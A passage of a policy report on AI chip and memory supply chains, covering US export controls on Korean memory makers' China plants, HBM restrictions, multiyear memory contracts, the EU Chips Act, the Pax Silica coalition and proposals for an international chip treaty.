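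These plants depend on American machines, so the October 2022 export controls could have crippled them. BIS exempted both companies from the controls but has since narrowed the exemption.

| Period | Arrangement | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year waiver | Continued deliveries of American equipment |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Validated end user status | Deliveries of approved items with no individual licences and no end date |
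| 2026 | Annual licence | Certain equipment and technology, up to set quantities |
| 2027 | Under negotiation | Not settled by 9 December 2026 |

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted and approved in advance to receive specified goods at specified sites. BIS created the status in 2007 for civilian buyers in China, and later used the same name in the AI Diffusion Rule for approved data-centre operators. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status from foreign chipmakers in China, calling the status a "Biden-era loophole". It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but did not intend to let them expand or upgrade.

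That distinction is hard to apply in a memory plant. Memory makers cut costs by fitting more data on each wafer, which requires new equipment, so a plant that only replaces worn-out machines gradually becomes uncompetitive. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that the two companies are nevertheless increasing spending on equipment for existing flash lines in China through 2027. Quantity limits also require plant operators to predict a year's needs in advance. If more pumps fail than expected, they may have to ask Washington for permission to buy another.

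Neither company had its 2027 licence by 9 December, as 권 (2026) reports in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. The delay alone is not alarming, because news of the 2026 approvals came only two days before the old status ended, but it gives American officials something to bargain with every December.

SK Hynix also tried to bargain through its subsidiary Solidigm, which argued that it needed more production in Dalian to help pay for the two flash plants it planned in New York. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Lutnick and Kessler seemed eager at first, but by late October Kessler was insisting that he did not want more American tools to expand or upgrade Chinese capacity. His department had not formally refused a licence for machines to fill empty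 clean rooms in Dalian. The Treasury, which would have had to waive its own limits on investment in China, was waiting for Commerce to decide.

Reuters reported on 4 December that Solidigm had dropped the plan, though the company says it has not decided. The security case for refusing is reasonable, because machines in Dalian would stay there if relations collapsed. But Solidigm's flash goes largely into data centres, so refusing also hurts American cloud companies.

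The MATCH Act's exemption for foreign-owned plants in China would not replace the annual licence, and it apparently covers only plants that already exist.

### The control on HBM

In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM itself. The test is

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack with a density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence, and BIS refuses licences for China by default. HBM2E, which dates from about 2020, has a density of about 4.2, because it moves roughly 460 gigabytes a second from an area of about 110 square millimetres. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made in South Korea, because Korean fabs use American machines.

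Samsung had the most to lose. Reuters reported in August 2024 that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year and that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated that China had obtained about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

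SemiAnalysis also alleged that intermediaries had got round the control through the exception for packaged memory, by attaching stacks to a cheap processor with solder weak enough for a Chinese buyer to remove them.

The legal trade in Nvidia chips uses the same exception on a much larger scale. Each H200 contains six HBM3E stacks, so the 600,000 reportedly in storage in Hong Kong contain 3.6 million. Nobody is likely to remove the stacks for reuse, but a Chinese company that uses an H200 no longer needs a Huawei chip with eight stacks. The export control on memory and the H200 licences therefore work against each other, at least if the aim is to limit China's total computing power.

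Chinese companies have responded by trying to make their own HBM. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has been developing HBM3. SemiAnalysis expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of those chips that year, which would need 4.8 million stacks. Huawei also announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use HBM of its own design.

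Leaked South Korean technology may account for part of China's progress. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, with passing Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. American export controls do little to stop engineers from changing jobs, so preventing such leaks depends on Korean trade-secret law.

The next dispute may be over bonding, the process that joins dies or whole wafers together. According to 권, the MATCH Act covers the machines that join HBM dies with heat and pressure, as well as newer machines that join them without solder. Hanmi, a South Korean company, is a leading maker of the heat-and-pressure machines, so the Korean government could face the same demand to match American rules as the Dutch and Japanese governments.

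China also has leverage here. The Chinese flash maker YMTC holds important patents on bonding wafers, and Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license them. Downing (2026) reports in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* that a draft Chinese rule would require Beijing's approval to export that technology. The draft also applies to DRAM, though not to finished memory chips.

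### Five-year contracts

Memory makers used to sell largely on short contracts, at prices that soared in a shortage and collapsed when new fabs opened. In 2026 their largest customers began signing multiyear contracts, of which Micron's are the best documented.

By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 of them, with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller companies in the car industry. Those outside the car industry typically run to the end of 2030. They are "take-or-pay" contracts, which means that the customer must pay for an agreed volume whether or not it still wants the memory. Together they account for about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its flash over the period. The largest ones also set a range for the price:

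- **Ceiling.** For existing products, the customer pays no more than the market price in the second quarter of 2026.
- **Floor.** The customer pays at least enough to give Micron a gross margin well above its best quarter in any earlier boom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, puts that earlier peak in the low 60s per cent.

Micron does not publish the floor, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Its gross margin was about 85% in the quarter to May, so memory that sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. At the same cost, a 62% margin corresponds to a price of about $40, so the floor must be above $40. If the market price rose to $150, the customer would still pay $100. If it fell to $30, the customer would pay over $40 while its competitors paid $30.

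The customers also promised $22 billion as security, about $18 billion of it in cash and the rest in bank guarantees. Micron can spend the cash as it likes, according to S&P Global (2026), and will return it in the later years of the contracts, so the deposits work much like a loan from the buyers. Cloud companies can afford such deposits, but a university or a start-up designing its first AI chip probably can't.

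鲍 reports that by the end of September Micron had 26 agreements and $32 billion of customer commitments. The minimum revenue from the contracts with defined prices had reached about $150 billion. That is less than Micron sells in three quarters at its current rate, because the minimum assumes the lowest permitted prices. The volumes matter more to other buyers than the revenue does, because customers had committed to more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027.

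SK Hynix has similar contracts with 14 customers, including large cloud companies. The contracts usually last five years and include deposits and an agreed price range, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. They reserve more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation.

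Some reservations are less firm. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centres, with a target of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of world output at the time. A letter of intent does not oblige anyone to buy or sell, whereas a customer that abandons a Micron contract loses its deposit.

Buyers also reserve packaging capacity in advance, though these contracts are less public. Nvidia reported $50.3 billion of commitments for inventory, supply and manufacturing capacity in October 2025. Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia had booked about 60% of the world's CoWoS packaging for 2026. A competitor with a good design and enough memory could still lack packaging because Nvidia had already reserved the lines it needed.

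### Prices, and buyers outside AI

Memory was cheap at the start of 2025. TrendForce's contract price for a common 8-gigabit DRAM chip then rose almost sevenfold, from $1.35 in March to $9.30 in December. The price of this older type of chip rose especially fast because the big three were moving production to newer types. Prices for the newer types then rose too, and Micron's average DRAM price increased by more than 60% in a single quarter in the spring of 2026.

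The world's DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. TrendForce put revenue for the same quarter a year earlier at $41.4 billion. Micron expects the industry to ship about a quarter more DRAM this year, measured in bits. If third-quarter shipments grew at that rate, the average price rose to about 3.7 times its earlier level because demand grew much faster than supply.

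SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. It expects the shortage to last until 2030 but is wary of another collapse. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that SK Hynix will build the shells of new fabs early but install machines only as demand requires. This is prudent for shareholders, but buyers would rather the company risked building too much.

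Companies that make phones and computers have suffered most. Micron expected both industries to sell fewer units in 2026, although higher prices would raise their revenue. In December 2025 it announced that it would stop selling Crucial memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising in the fourth quarter, but more slowly, partly because phone and PC makers can hardly pay more. Contracts now also cap the price of about half of all purchases.

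The shortage has helped some smaller suppliers. Nanya, a Taiwanese company that makes older types of DRAM, increased its revenue by 60% in one quarter.

AI companies also pay more when memory prices rise. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimates that memory accounts for about 35% of capital spending on AI infrastructure, and has called high prices a possible "tax" on data centres. But unlike a phone maker, a cloud company can often pass the cost on or accept a lower profit to get computing power sooner.

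### South Korea between two governments

South Korea's government has supported its memory makers mainly with money and diplomacy. In early 2025 it raised the tax credit for large chipmakers' investments from 15% to 20%. It also restricts transfers of advanced memory technology abroad, much as Taiwan does for TSMC's processes. It has not published a policy on which countries should get HBM. In practice, American law determines whether China can buy it, and the memory makers choose among other buyers.

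The US government wants more of the production to move to America. In January 2026 Lutnick told memory makers that they could build there or pay a 100% tariff. South Korea had some protection, because in November 2025 it obtained a promise of chip tariffs no worse than those of any country with a comparable chip trade, which in effect meant Taiwan. But that protection depends on Taiwan's terms, which have kept changing.

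In August 2026, SK Hynix broke ground on a packaging plant in Indiana that will cost more than $4 billion. The plant will package HBM but will not make the DRAM dies. Samsung's new fab in Texas will make processors for other companies, not memory. Neither project would replace the Korean memory fabs in a crisis.

The United States complains that South Korea has too much factory capacity, which is strange in the case of memory because it is in short supply. An industry expert whom 권 interviewed urged the Korean government to rebut the complaint, because Samsung and SK Hynix are reluctant to argue with Washington in public. Both companies also need their licences for China renewed.

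### Can governments see or override the contracts?

Investors currently learn more about memory contracts from company disclosures than from anything supply-chain regulators publish. Micron disclosed its $100 billion of minimum revenue in June because accounting rules required it, but those rules did not require it to say how much HBM each customer gets each month.

The Defense Production Act lets the US government put orders for national defence ahead of others, but most of the world's HBM comes from South Korea, and Micron's new fab in Idaho will not produce its first wafers until mid-2027. The Korean government has an emergency law that lets it direct what producers make and sell. It used that law for face masks in 2020 and for urea, which diesel engines need, in 2021. There is no sign that it has considered using the law for memory, and taking HBM from American customers would invite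 retaliation.

The European Union wrote a law for this kind of problem after a chip shortage stopped car production in 2021. The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, has the Commission and member states monitor the supply chain for early signs of trouble. If a shortage seriously threatens critical sectors such as health or energy, the Commission can propose that the member governments declare a crisis. It can then take three emergency measures:

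1. It can require chip companies to provide information about their production and capacity.
2. It can order certain factories to make chips for critical sectors first. This applies to factories that have received a special status under the act, or that accepted the obligation in return for public money.
3. It can buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to.

*Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* (Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena, 2022), written while the act was still a proposal, argued that officials would lack the data to foresee a shortage. Companies had little reason to share it. When the US Commerce Department asked for information about the shortage in 2021, only 44 of the 164 respondents were semiconductor companies. Specialist forecasts of the chip market a year ahead were off by about 6% on average, and in late 2014 all the forecasters the paper examined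 predicted growth before a year of decline. The Commission expected to need only nine extra staff for the whole act. Kleinhans and his colleagues wanted carmakers and other chip buyers to monitor their own suppliers, and governments to study long-term dependencies.

The Commission answered that industry schemes "look only at individual supply chains" and leave out some of the industries that use chips. This is fair, because a carmaker has no reason to find out whether hospitals are short of the same part. The final act also added a long-term mapping exercise of the kind critics had recommended.

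Forecasting has not become easier since. In June 2026 Micron's quarterly revenue was about 16% higher than expected by analysts who follow the company full-time and were predicting only one quarter. The Commission can know about the present shortage without a good forecast, though, because suppliers announce it every three months. Its greater difficulty is that nobody makes DRAM in the EU, so there is no memory factory there that it could order to put hospitals first. If it used joint purchasing, it would have to wait behind companies that have already paid deposits.

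The dispute over Nexperia in October 2025 was a better test, because the company makes simple parts and produces many of its wafers in Germany. Carmakers warned that production would stop, but the EU did not declare a crisis. Afterwards Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued that Europe needed a clearer view of stocks and coming shortages, and more than one source of supply. The Commission was already consulting on a revision, called Chips Act 2.0, which all 27 member governments supported. One obvious weakness to fix is that officials can compel companies to answer questions only after the EU declares a crisis, when it may be too late to build up stocks.

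For now, European carmakers depend more on Micron's choices than on the Commission's powers. Micron called its nine agreements with smaller car-industry customers a commitment to an "important sector". Those agreements generally last three years, while its agreements with other customers usually last five.

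## Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that want their AI supply chains to depend less on China. It is the first international body to cover the whole chain, from mines and refineries to chip factories and data centres. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. It is the nearest thing the AI chip trade has to a new institution, but its members have so far agreed only on principles and working groups and have not set any rules.

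### The first declaration

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed Pax Silica and launched it on 12 December 2025. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists representatives of eight other countries at the event, with guests from Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD. According to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, the founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the UAE attended but did not sign at the launch.

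The *Pax Silica Declaration* is only about 500 words long, and the governments promise very little. They "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". They say what they *will* do only once, when they commit to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is the most valuable sentence in the text for a country that has to ask the US government for chips, but it creates no right to any, and each government decides for itself which partners it trusts.

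The sentence on export controls is even weaker. The signatories "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies. The word "respective" lets each government keep its own controls. The Dutch government could therefore sign in June 2026 while rejecting American demands over ASML's older machines, and Congress could continue with the MATCH Act, which would impose those demands by law.

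The declaration does not mention China, but its passages on overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices" repeat common American and European complaints about Chinese industry, so readers have generally understood it to be about China.

### Counting the members

Published membership figures for Pax Silica range from ten to "dozens", mainly because it has produced three documents and a government can sign one without signing the others.

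| Document | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains and economic security |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI, and growth ahead of strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protecting technology and infrastructure |

Qatar became the eighth signatory of the first declaration on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. The UAE and India joined soon afterwards. The largest group joined in June, when Helberg held a summit in Washington. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined that week. Helberg said that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would also join, bringing the total to 24 members, according to *EU joining Pax Silica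 comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

Reports differ even on how many parties joined that week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) gives ten new countries. The difference may be due to how each counted the EU, which is not a country but signed alongside several of its members.

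Larger counts of the coalition's members usually include signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* (2026) describes a coalition of "dozens of countries", including Italy. But Italy is not on the member list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published on the day of the June summit, so Il Foglio was probably counting signatories of the statement. Signing it is a much smaller step than joining the coalition, because the statement concerns domestic AI policy and involves no cooperation on chips or minerals.

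### What ten governments signed in San Francisco

By November Helberg wanted something stronger, so he invited the founders and early members to a retreat in San Francisco. The seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India signed a second declaration there on 15 November. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which carries an Indian news agency's account of the text, quotes the State Department as promising "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

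The baseline consists of two broad categories of things to protect, sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials, knowledge and the means of production. A technology counts as sensitive if a hostile actor that stole or acquired it could gain a serious military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or could endanger national or economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that run them.

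These definitions are hard to apply. A hostile government could surely gain a military advantage from several hundred thousand Nvidia H200s, so the chip seems to qualify as sensitive, yet the United States was still willing to license its sale to China when it signed. The definition names no hostile government and sets no performance level at which a chip becomes sensitive, whereas American export law includes a number that anyone can check against a datasheet. Somebody has to judge whether a chip could cause the harm described, and the ten governments have no joint body to do that.

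They did propose five working groups:

1. Policies that favour innovation.
2. The use of AI in important industries.
3. Cooperation along the supply chain.
4. "Safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security.
5. Security and resilience.

Two of the five are mainly about promoting AI. The last would be well suited to comparing evidence on smuggling or agreeing on how to check where chips go, but its mandate is so general that it could focus on cybersecurity instead.

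The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies on sensitive technology, which goes a little further than the "importance of cooperation" in the first text, but each country still sets its own policies. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, notes that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint export restrictions. Published accounts also mention no secretariat, procedure for settling disputes or penalty for a member that ignores the declaration. If Japan thought the UAE was letting chips through to China, it could raise the matter in a working group, but no rule would oblige the UAE to answer.

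Pax Silica's main weakness is that its members have not put in writing whom they are controlling or what they will not sell. The lack of a treaty matters less. The Cold War committee CoCom had no treaty either, only a small office in Paris, and it lasted more than forty years. Its members had agreed on whom they were controlling and kept common lists of what they would not sell.

Pax Silica has the beginnings of experimentalist governance in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense, but it lacks a way for members to compare results and learn from them. The working groups could provide one if members gave them data, such as the number of licences refused or the number of chips that inspectors could not find. Governments, including the US government, usually treat such figures as confidential.

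### The money

The State Department announced on 26 March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this and other promised money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

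| Project | Announced | Appropriated or awarded | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Cargo verification, starting in Panama | Up to $50 million | No award confirmed by mid-November | None confirmed |
| Industrial hub in the Philippines | A site of about 16 square kilometres | Philippine government has agreed to develop it | None confirmed |

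Even if the whole $250 million arrived, it would cover only about a sixteenth of the cost of SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana. It could do far more for minerals. The US Geological Survey estimated that the world produced about 760 tonnes of raw gallium in 2024, and at $400 a kilogram that is worth roughly $300 million. A fund of this size could help to restart several refineries outside China. But keeping them in business if Chinese producers undercut them again would take years of guaranteed purchases, which a single grant would not provide.

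In its report on the 2027 budget, a Senate committee calls for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica. Bureaucracy Times points out that such a report is not law, and that a broad strategy might not identify the recipients of any money.

### Checking cargo in Panama

The Panama project, called the Silicon Highway, would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to pick out suspicious shipments, and let trusted ones through faster. It would also verify shipments cryptographically, which usually means that whoever handles the goods signs the record with a secret digital key, so that later changes are easy to detect.

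The State Department invited applications on 12 August and closed the competition eight days later, on 20 August. That is very little time for a system that customs officers in several countries may come to rely on, and it favours companies that already knew what the department wanted. The official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, although the department spoke of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times reasonably treats this as a discrepancy to explain, not as proof that the money did not exist.

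The system might catch some of the smuggling that worries American officials by exposing false declarations, such as servers shipped as computer parts. But a signature only shows that a record hasn't been altered since it was signed. A smuggler can still sign a false description, so someone would have to inspect the shipment. The system would also do nothing about chips that reach the declared buyer and are later moved elsewhere, which is one possibility in the Megaspeed case. And most AI chips travel by air from Taiwan and its neighbours, far from Panama.

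Panama makes more sense as a place to test the software than as a place to find chips. If the software works there, the department could extend it to Singapore or Malaysia, and the department's guidance to applicants allows for expansion to other countries. A government considering whether to adopt it would want to know who could see its companies' shipping data and how a company wrongly marked as risky could get the mistake corrected.

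### The hub in the Philippines

Pax Silica's most visible project is an industrial hub for manufacturing and data centres, which the Philippine government has agreed to develop at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, cites a New York Times report that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against it. Farmers, students and activists fear that the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of the area's Indigenous Ayta people.

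The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. At 180 litres per person, that is as much as half a million people use at home. Actual use would depend on what companies build there, and data centres can use much less water if their operators accept higher electricity bills for cooling. But the protesters can hardly judge how much water the hub would use until the government says which companies are coming.

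The plan is plausible as industrial policy. The Philippines already packages and tests many ordinary chips, work that needs far less specialised equipment than a leading-edge fab, and Nexperia is expanding there to replace its Chinese plant. Every member would benefit from a second source of these chips. The Ayta would bear much of the burden and get little of the benefit, and they had no part in the diplomacy that led to the project. If the protests stop the project, Pax Silica will lose its best chance of a concrete result from its first few years.

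### The American AI Exports Program

Pax Silica is meant to secure the inputs for AI, while a separate programme, the American AI Exports Program, promotes exports of the finished product. President Trump created the programme by executive order in July 2025 and put the Commerce Department in charge. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The government can then help foreign customers buy them, for instance with loans or guarantees.

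*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin research institute GPPi, describes the programme's offering as a menu of AI that is mostly made in America. According to the paper, the programme runs alongside Pax Silica, and membership of one does not bring the benefits of the other. Companies in the programme must still obey the export controls, so a Singaporean company could choose a package endorsed by the Commerce Department and then have to wait for a licence from the same department to import the chips.

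The two efforts could support each other. Pax Silica's members are obvious customers, and the opportunity statement commits its signatories to the light regulation that American sellers like. But a buyer of the full package depends on one country for chips, software and models. GPPi notes that the US government has recently used export controls on AI models too, and calls its use of controls "somewhat erratic". A careful buyer might take the American chips and get the rest elsewhere, although the programme is meant to sell the whole package.

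### Why governments join

A government that stays out of Pax Silica could have no say in it if it later becomes important, and joining requires almost nothing of it. That is enough to explain why many governments signed, though some members also have more specific aims.

The EU had doubts about joining Pax Silica. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* treated the absence of the EU and the Netherlands early in 2026 as a sign of a wider rift with the United States. When the European Commission did sign, it said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that the initiative would strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business, and it presented signing as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". Tao relays a Euronews report that the French government regarded Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", and that the Commission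 answered by stressing that the declaration was not legally binding.

That argument was harder to make about the San Francisco text. Days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk of losing freedom to regulate. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign later that week. On 24 November an official Chinese newspaper still counted ten participants, with Britain the only European one. In the summer an EU official had told Axios for *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

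India mainly wants access to technology. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped its chip imports, and a place among "trusted partners" makes similar treatment harder to justify. Much of the Indian press took Pax Silica for a semiconductor club, although the State Department had always described it as being about AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A semiconductor club might bring India factories, but members of an AI coalition may see it mainly as a market and a source of engineers.

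Qatar and the UAE have money and energy, but they need American licences for chips and want influence over the terms. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help set standards for controlling technology "rather than having something that gets imposed". The UAE currently has a seat in five working groups but no vote on American rules.

That seat did not exempt Singapore from US export controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the US government announced that exporting advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore, would require a licence, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported. Singapore was the only one of the five that had signed. Its government gave no sign of having had advance warning, and its ministries said they were studying the details. A government spokesperson called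 Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said that it did not condone companies that used it to break other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026).

American officials could answer that the two decisions do not conflict, because a government can be trustworthy while some companies in its territory are not, and a licence requirement is a way to check those companies. This is fair, but it applies equally to Japan and Britain, which got no such requirement. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, nevertheless offered to help the US government check how companies use AI chips there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Pax Silica may have made that offer a little easier, though Singapore had already helped American agents inspect Megaspeed in 2025, before the coalition existed.

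The most important absentee is Taiwan, which attended the launch only as a guest and is not in the published lists of members. Most members do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and signing jointly with it would anger China, with which all members trade. The United States can deal with Taiwan through the two sides' unofficial offices, as it did over tariffs in January. The other members therefore discuss the supply of AI chips without Taiwan, which makes them, and rely on the United States to relay information.

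### China's objections and a rival organisation

China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to "small circles" that exclude others. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the official Science and Technology Daily, argued in more detail that supply chains limited to American allies would raise costs, slow development and shut companies out of the Chinese market. It also quoted the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, which had pointed out in January that the first declaration had no "implementation mechanism".

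The paper is right about the missing mechanism, and probably right about costs, since companies bought Chinese gallium because it was cheap. Its appeal to openness is less convincing, because China restricts exports of the same minerals that Pax Silica's members are trying to buy elsewhere. Those restrictions gave members a stronger reason to join than American speeches did.

The Chinese government has also begun to build its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping launched it in July 2026, and Kazakhstan joined both groups, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the opportunity statement. The draft included a warning that they could not also join the Chinese framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026).

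The request in the letter is a large one for governments that have received very little. Kazakhstan exports minerals to China, with which it shares a long border, while Pax Silica offers it a fund that may not have any money yet. If Kazakhstan had to choose, it might well leave. The choice is easier for the Netherlands or Japan, because their alliances with the United States matter far more to them than either AI group. Under a strict rule against double membership, Pax Silica would therefore mostly lose the mineral producers and poorer countries that it recruited in 2026, and keep the rich allies that would cooperate anyway.

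### Proposals for a chip treaty

Scholars have designed institutions that would do much more. Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). His models are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under the NPT most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return kept access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield would offer access to AI chips on similar terms. For a country such as Indonesia it would work roughly like this:

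1. Indonesia passes a law on the most powerful AI systems. Developers might have to assess risks before a large training run, and data centres to report how customers use them.
2. A new international AI agency examines the law and how well Indonesia enforces it, and then certifies the country.
3. Countries that make advanced chips sell them to Indonesia because it has the certificate. They do not sell to countries without one.
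4. If Indonesia stops enforcing its law, it loses the certificate and its supply of new chips.

The chips already in Indonesia would keep running. But AI chips go out of date within several years, so the threat would regain its force each time data centres needed to replace them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes a related scheme in which an international body would also certify countries rather than companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well governments supervise airlines. Members could refuse both to sell AI inputs to an uncertified country and to buy products made with its AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, Barnett and two co-authors, goes much further. It would place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s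 under international monitoring, compared with a threshold of about 760 H100s in the American data-centre rule.

| | Pax Silica | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What members promise | To cooperate, in general terms | To regulate powerful AI and sell chips only to certified countries |
| What they get | Meetings, and perhaps investment | Access to advanced chips |
| Who checks | Nobody | An international agency |
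| What happens to a member that breaks its promise | Nothing specified | It loses access to new chips |
| China | Outside, and the unnamed target | Could join if it met the standard |

Under Belfield's offer, countries that buy chips would know what conditions they had to meet, which is a large attraction. At present Indonesia cannot tell what would end its American licence requirement. A certificate with written conditions would be better, even if the conditions were strict. But the offer would lose much of its value if buyers had another source of chips. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would not even meet demand in China, so for now refusing the offer would leave most countries short of computing power. If Huawei had millions of chips to export in 2030, those countries could buy them instead.

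Buyers would also have to trust the sellers to keep their commitments. The US government has changed its approach to foreign data centres twice since January 2025, and the latest change imposed a licence requirement on a partner the day after a signing ceremony. A treaty could bind the government more firmly than a BIS rule can, but it would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties before.

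The US government has its own reasons to refuse a treaty that entitles certified countries to buy chips. American officials could no longer ask for anything else in exchange. The UAE and Saudi Arabia made their investment pledges while waiting for licences. Much of that money may never arrive, but a president who can announce it has little reason to let an international agency decide who gets chips. From an American point of view, the best argument for a treaty is that it would help with enforcement. BIS has very few officers abroad, and an international inspectorate would carry out inspections that BIS cannot afford to do itself.

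China is the hardest case, because access to chips may not tempt its government. Chinese officials have already held back H200s that American officials were willing to license. A government that holds back chips to build up its own industry is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centres so that it can buy more. It might be more interested in a promise that inspectors would visit American data centres too. Neither Belfield's main incentive nor any amount of Nvidia hardware can replace that promise, but American companies would object that inspectors could learn their trade secrets.

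The nuclear precedent also shows how uneven such a bargain can be. The NPT allowed five countries to keep their weapons and asked all others to go without. India refused to sign, called the treaty discriminatory, and built a bomb. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters let it buy civilian nuclear technology anyway. Israel did not sign either, and both countries are now members of Pax Silica. India in particular would look closely at a chip treaty that required Indian companies to have a certificate to train AI models but let American companies train any model they liked.

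A less ambitious model, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, may suit Pax Silica better. Exporting countries formed the group after India's first nuclear test in 1974, and it has no treaty. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods, tell one another when they refuse a sale, and consult before selling what another member has refused, a practice called "no undercut". Under the same practice for chipmaking machines, if the United States stopped Lam Research from selling SMIC an etching machine, Japan would consult the American government before letting Tokyo Electron take the order.

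Pax Silica has suitable members for a rule that a government must consult any member that has refused an export before it approves the same export itself. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all signed its first declaration, and Russia, which can block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, is not a member. The members could start with a short list of machines and leave chips, a harder subject, until later. But the rule would also bind the United States. If the Dutch government refused to allow the sale of a listed item to China, American officials would have to consult it before letting an American company make the same sale, and they have shown no sign of wanting to do so.
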